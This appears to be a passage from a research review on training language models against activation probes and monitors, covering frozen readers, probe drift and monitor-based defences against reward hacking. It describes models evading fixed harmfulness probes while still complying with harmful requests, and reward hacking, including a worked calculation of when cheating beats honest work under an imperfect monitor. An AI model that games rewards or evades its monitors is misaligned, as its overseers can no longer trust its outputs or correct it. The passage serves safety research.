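During training, the scoring probes read the activations of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. The original model acts as a frozen reader. If $y$ is the text, $h_\theta(y)$ the activations of the model being trained and $h_0(y)$ those of the original, the two possible rewards are

$$r_{live} = f(h_\theta(y)), \qquad r_{frozen} = f(h_0(y))$$

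Training with a live reader changes both the text and the activations, so the reward can rise even if the text stays the same. The model can only increase its reward by writing something different if the reader is frozen, because the same text then always gets the same reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen reader for this reason.

A frozen reader can still misjudge text. If it scores a certain kind of false correction highly, training will make that kind more common, just as it would with true corrections that score highly. The misleading answers that made up 1% of the worked example could become a much larger share.

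Wolf and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a model to write programming puzzles of a useful difficulty. The reward came from a probe that estimated whether a second model would solve a puzzle in one to three of eight attempts. Training raised the share of puzzles that really fell in this range from 10.1% to 20.0%, but it also raised the share about sorting from 32% to 74%. The reward had no term for variety. When they used the lower of two probes' scores instead, the share about sorting was still 69%, and the share of useful puzzles fell to 17.3%.

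Gemma's training also had side effects. The original model maintained 29–43% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, but the trained model maintained none, because the reward gave no credit for doing so. Gemma also learned the easier skill, retracting claims, before it learned to fix them. By step 60 it correctly retracted 50% of the flagged hallucinations but fixed fewer than 3%. Training included a penalty that grew when retractions were too common, and by the end Gemma correctly retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

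#### Accuracy on the trained model

Keeping a frozen reader after training takes a lot of extra compute, because the system has to run two models. Prasad and colleagues therefore tested whether the probes could read the trained model's activations instead.

The hallucination probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on the original model, measured on claims that Gemini had marked out. The paper gives no AUROC for the trained model. With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims flagged in the trained model's text at the fixed threshold were real hallucinations, and the probes detected 56% of all hallucinations. Without insertion, the figures were 88% and 61%. The detection rate on the original model without insertion works out to 62%, so training barely changed it. That is encouraging for monitoring, but this probe was only used to choose which claims to reconsider and was never part of the reward.

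For the probes that did supply the reward, the researchers chose the best of 32 attempts using activations from either the trained model or the original model. Both methods resolved about 55% of flagged hallucinations. This is a weak test, because a single attempt by the trained model already resolved 52%, so even a much worse ranking of the attempts might have given a similar result.

#### Fixed weights on a changing model

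Even when a probe's weights are fixed, the activations it reads can change as the model trains. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models directly against probes that read their live activations. It reports that when the weights of harmfulness probes stayed fixed, the training loss fell to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests.

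Updating the probes throughout training worked much better. On prompts that press a model to contradict its stated beliefs, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on probe type. The researchers picked the training stage with the highest honesty score, apparently using the same 100 prompts, which may have inflated these figures slightly. New probes fitted after training still detected dishonesty with AUROCs of 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 before. Training against a detector can therefore produce either honesty or evasion, as Taufeeque and colleagues also found in 2026.

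### Monitors during reinforcement learning

A monitor can also act as a check on another reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda studied this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), using Qwen3-4B and three flawed tasks. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting such a flaw. In one task, the model wrote short biographies and the reward gave double weight to the number of claims. Without a monitor, the model's score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of correct claims fell from 23% to 11%.

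In early experiments, simple logistic-regression probes that averaged activations over the response, or read only its last token, were very sensitive to length and became unreliable as responses grew during training. Other probes scored each token separately, but these scores were hard to combine into one judgement of several paragraphs. Wong and colleagues settled on attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token before producing a single score. They give no figures for the simpler probes' failures, so how much better attention pooling worked is unknown.

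The hallucination probe remained unreliable even with a better design. It detected 68% of reward hacks in a test before training, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. With the improved settings, using the probe lowered the rate of reward hacking by 9 percentage points, while using a stronger language model as a judge lowered it by 86 percentage points.

This study and Prasad and colleagues' differ in too many ways to attribute their apparently opposite results to the frozen reader. Wong and colleagues' probe was trained on a different dataset and had an AUROC of only 0.68 on the biographies, against 0.94 for the Gemma probe. Their reward also increased when the model added claims, whether true or false.

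#### Why accuracy before training isn't enough

Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with simulated ones that made errors at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. A model can't learn to exploit random errors because they have no pattern.

Their coding task shows how a random monitor changes the incentives. Code that runs earns 0.5, apparently passing the tests earns another 3, and a flag from the monitor costs 3. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, the average reward for cheating is

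$$0.5 + 3 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

A model that honestly solves 35% of the problems, and gets flagged by mistake 10% of the time, averages

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Honest work earns a higher reward than cheating in this example, but if the monitor were 70% accurate, cheating would earn 1.4 and honest work 0.65. The two rewards are equal at 82.5% accuracy. A real monitor may start well above this level and fall below it as training changes the model's answers.

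Wong and colleagues recommend checking whether a monitor's errors follow a pattern, as well as counting them. They also recommend low thresholds, which catch more bad answers but raise more false alarms, more capable language models as judges, and, where possible, probes trained on examples from the task itself. When a probe flags an answer, they suggest leaving it out of training instead of penalising it.

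Their last recommendation is to include easier problems, so that honest attempts earn rewards more often. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard coding problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on the easy ones. The evidence for some of this advice is mixed, because easier examples and leaving out flagged answers both made the probe slightly less effective in the biography task. No method completely prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance, and all the experiments trained the same small model.

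### Drift without pressure on the probe

Training for an unrelated purpose can make a frozen probe less accurate by changing how the model represents the same information. Suppose right answers average 1 and wrong answers −1 along the probe's direction, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The probe's AUROC is then $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.92, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution function. If training rotates the direction that separates right from wrong answers by 60 degrees, the gap along the probe's original direction halves, and the frozen probe's AUROC falls to $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.76. A refitted probe would still reach 0.92.

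A rotation of more than 90 degrees would make the frozen probe score below chance, but so could training labels that never separated truth from the prescribed answer.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured drift in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during reinforcement learning on code. Their probe identified which of several listed items the prompt had paired with a given name, so it measured memory of the prompt rather than correctness. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. With probes refitted during training, it fell only to 79.2%, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest may reflect information that the model no longer represented or that a linear probe could no longer read.

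Drift can be much faster. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Undoing a rotation of the activations corrected about half of the drift. Correcting all of it required a transformation that also stretched or skewed them.

The design of a probe that predicts how well a model will perform seems to affect whether the probe stays accurate as the model trains. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) fitted probes at one stage of a model's initial training and applied them to later stages. One design's AUROC stayed at about 0.75 up to the final version of the model, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

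Some training barely changes a model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary run on models trained from their base versions by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and a safety probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. The paper draws no general conclusion about reinforcement learning, because these models changed too little to show whether a probe would still work after a larger change.

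A developer can avoid drift by running the new model's answers through the old model, but then the signal reflects only what the old model had learned. If an update adds a new fact, the old model may give a low score to a correct answer that relies on it.
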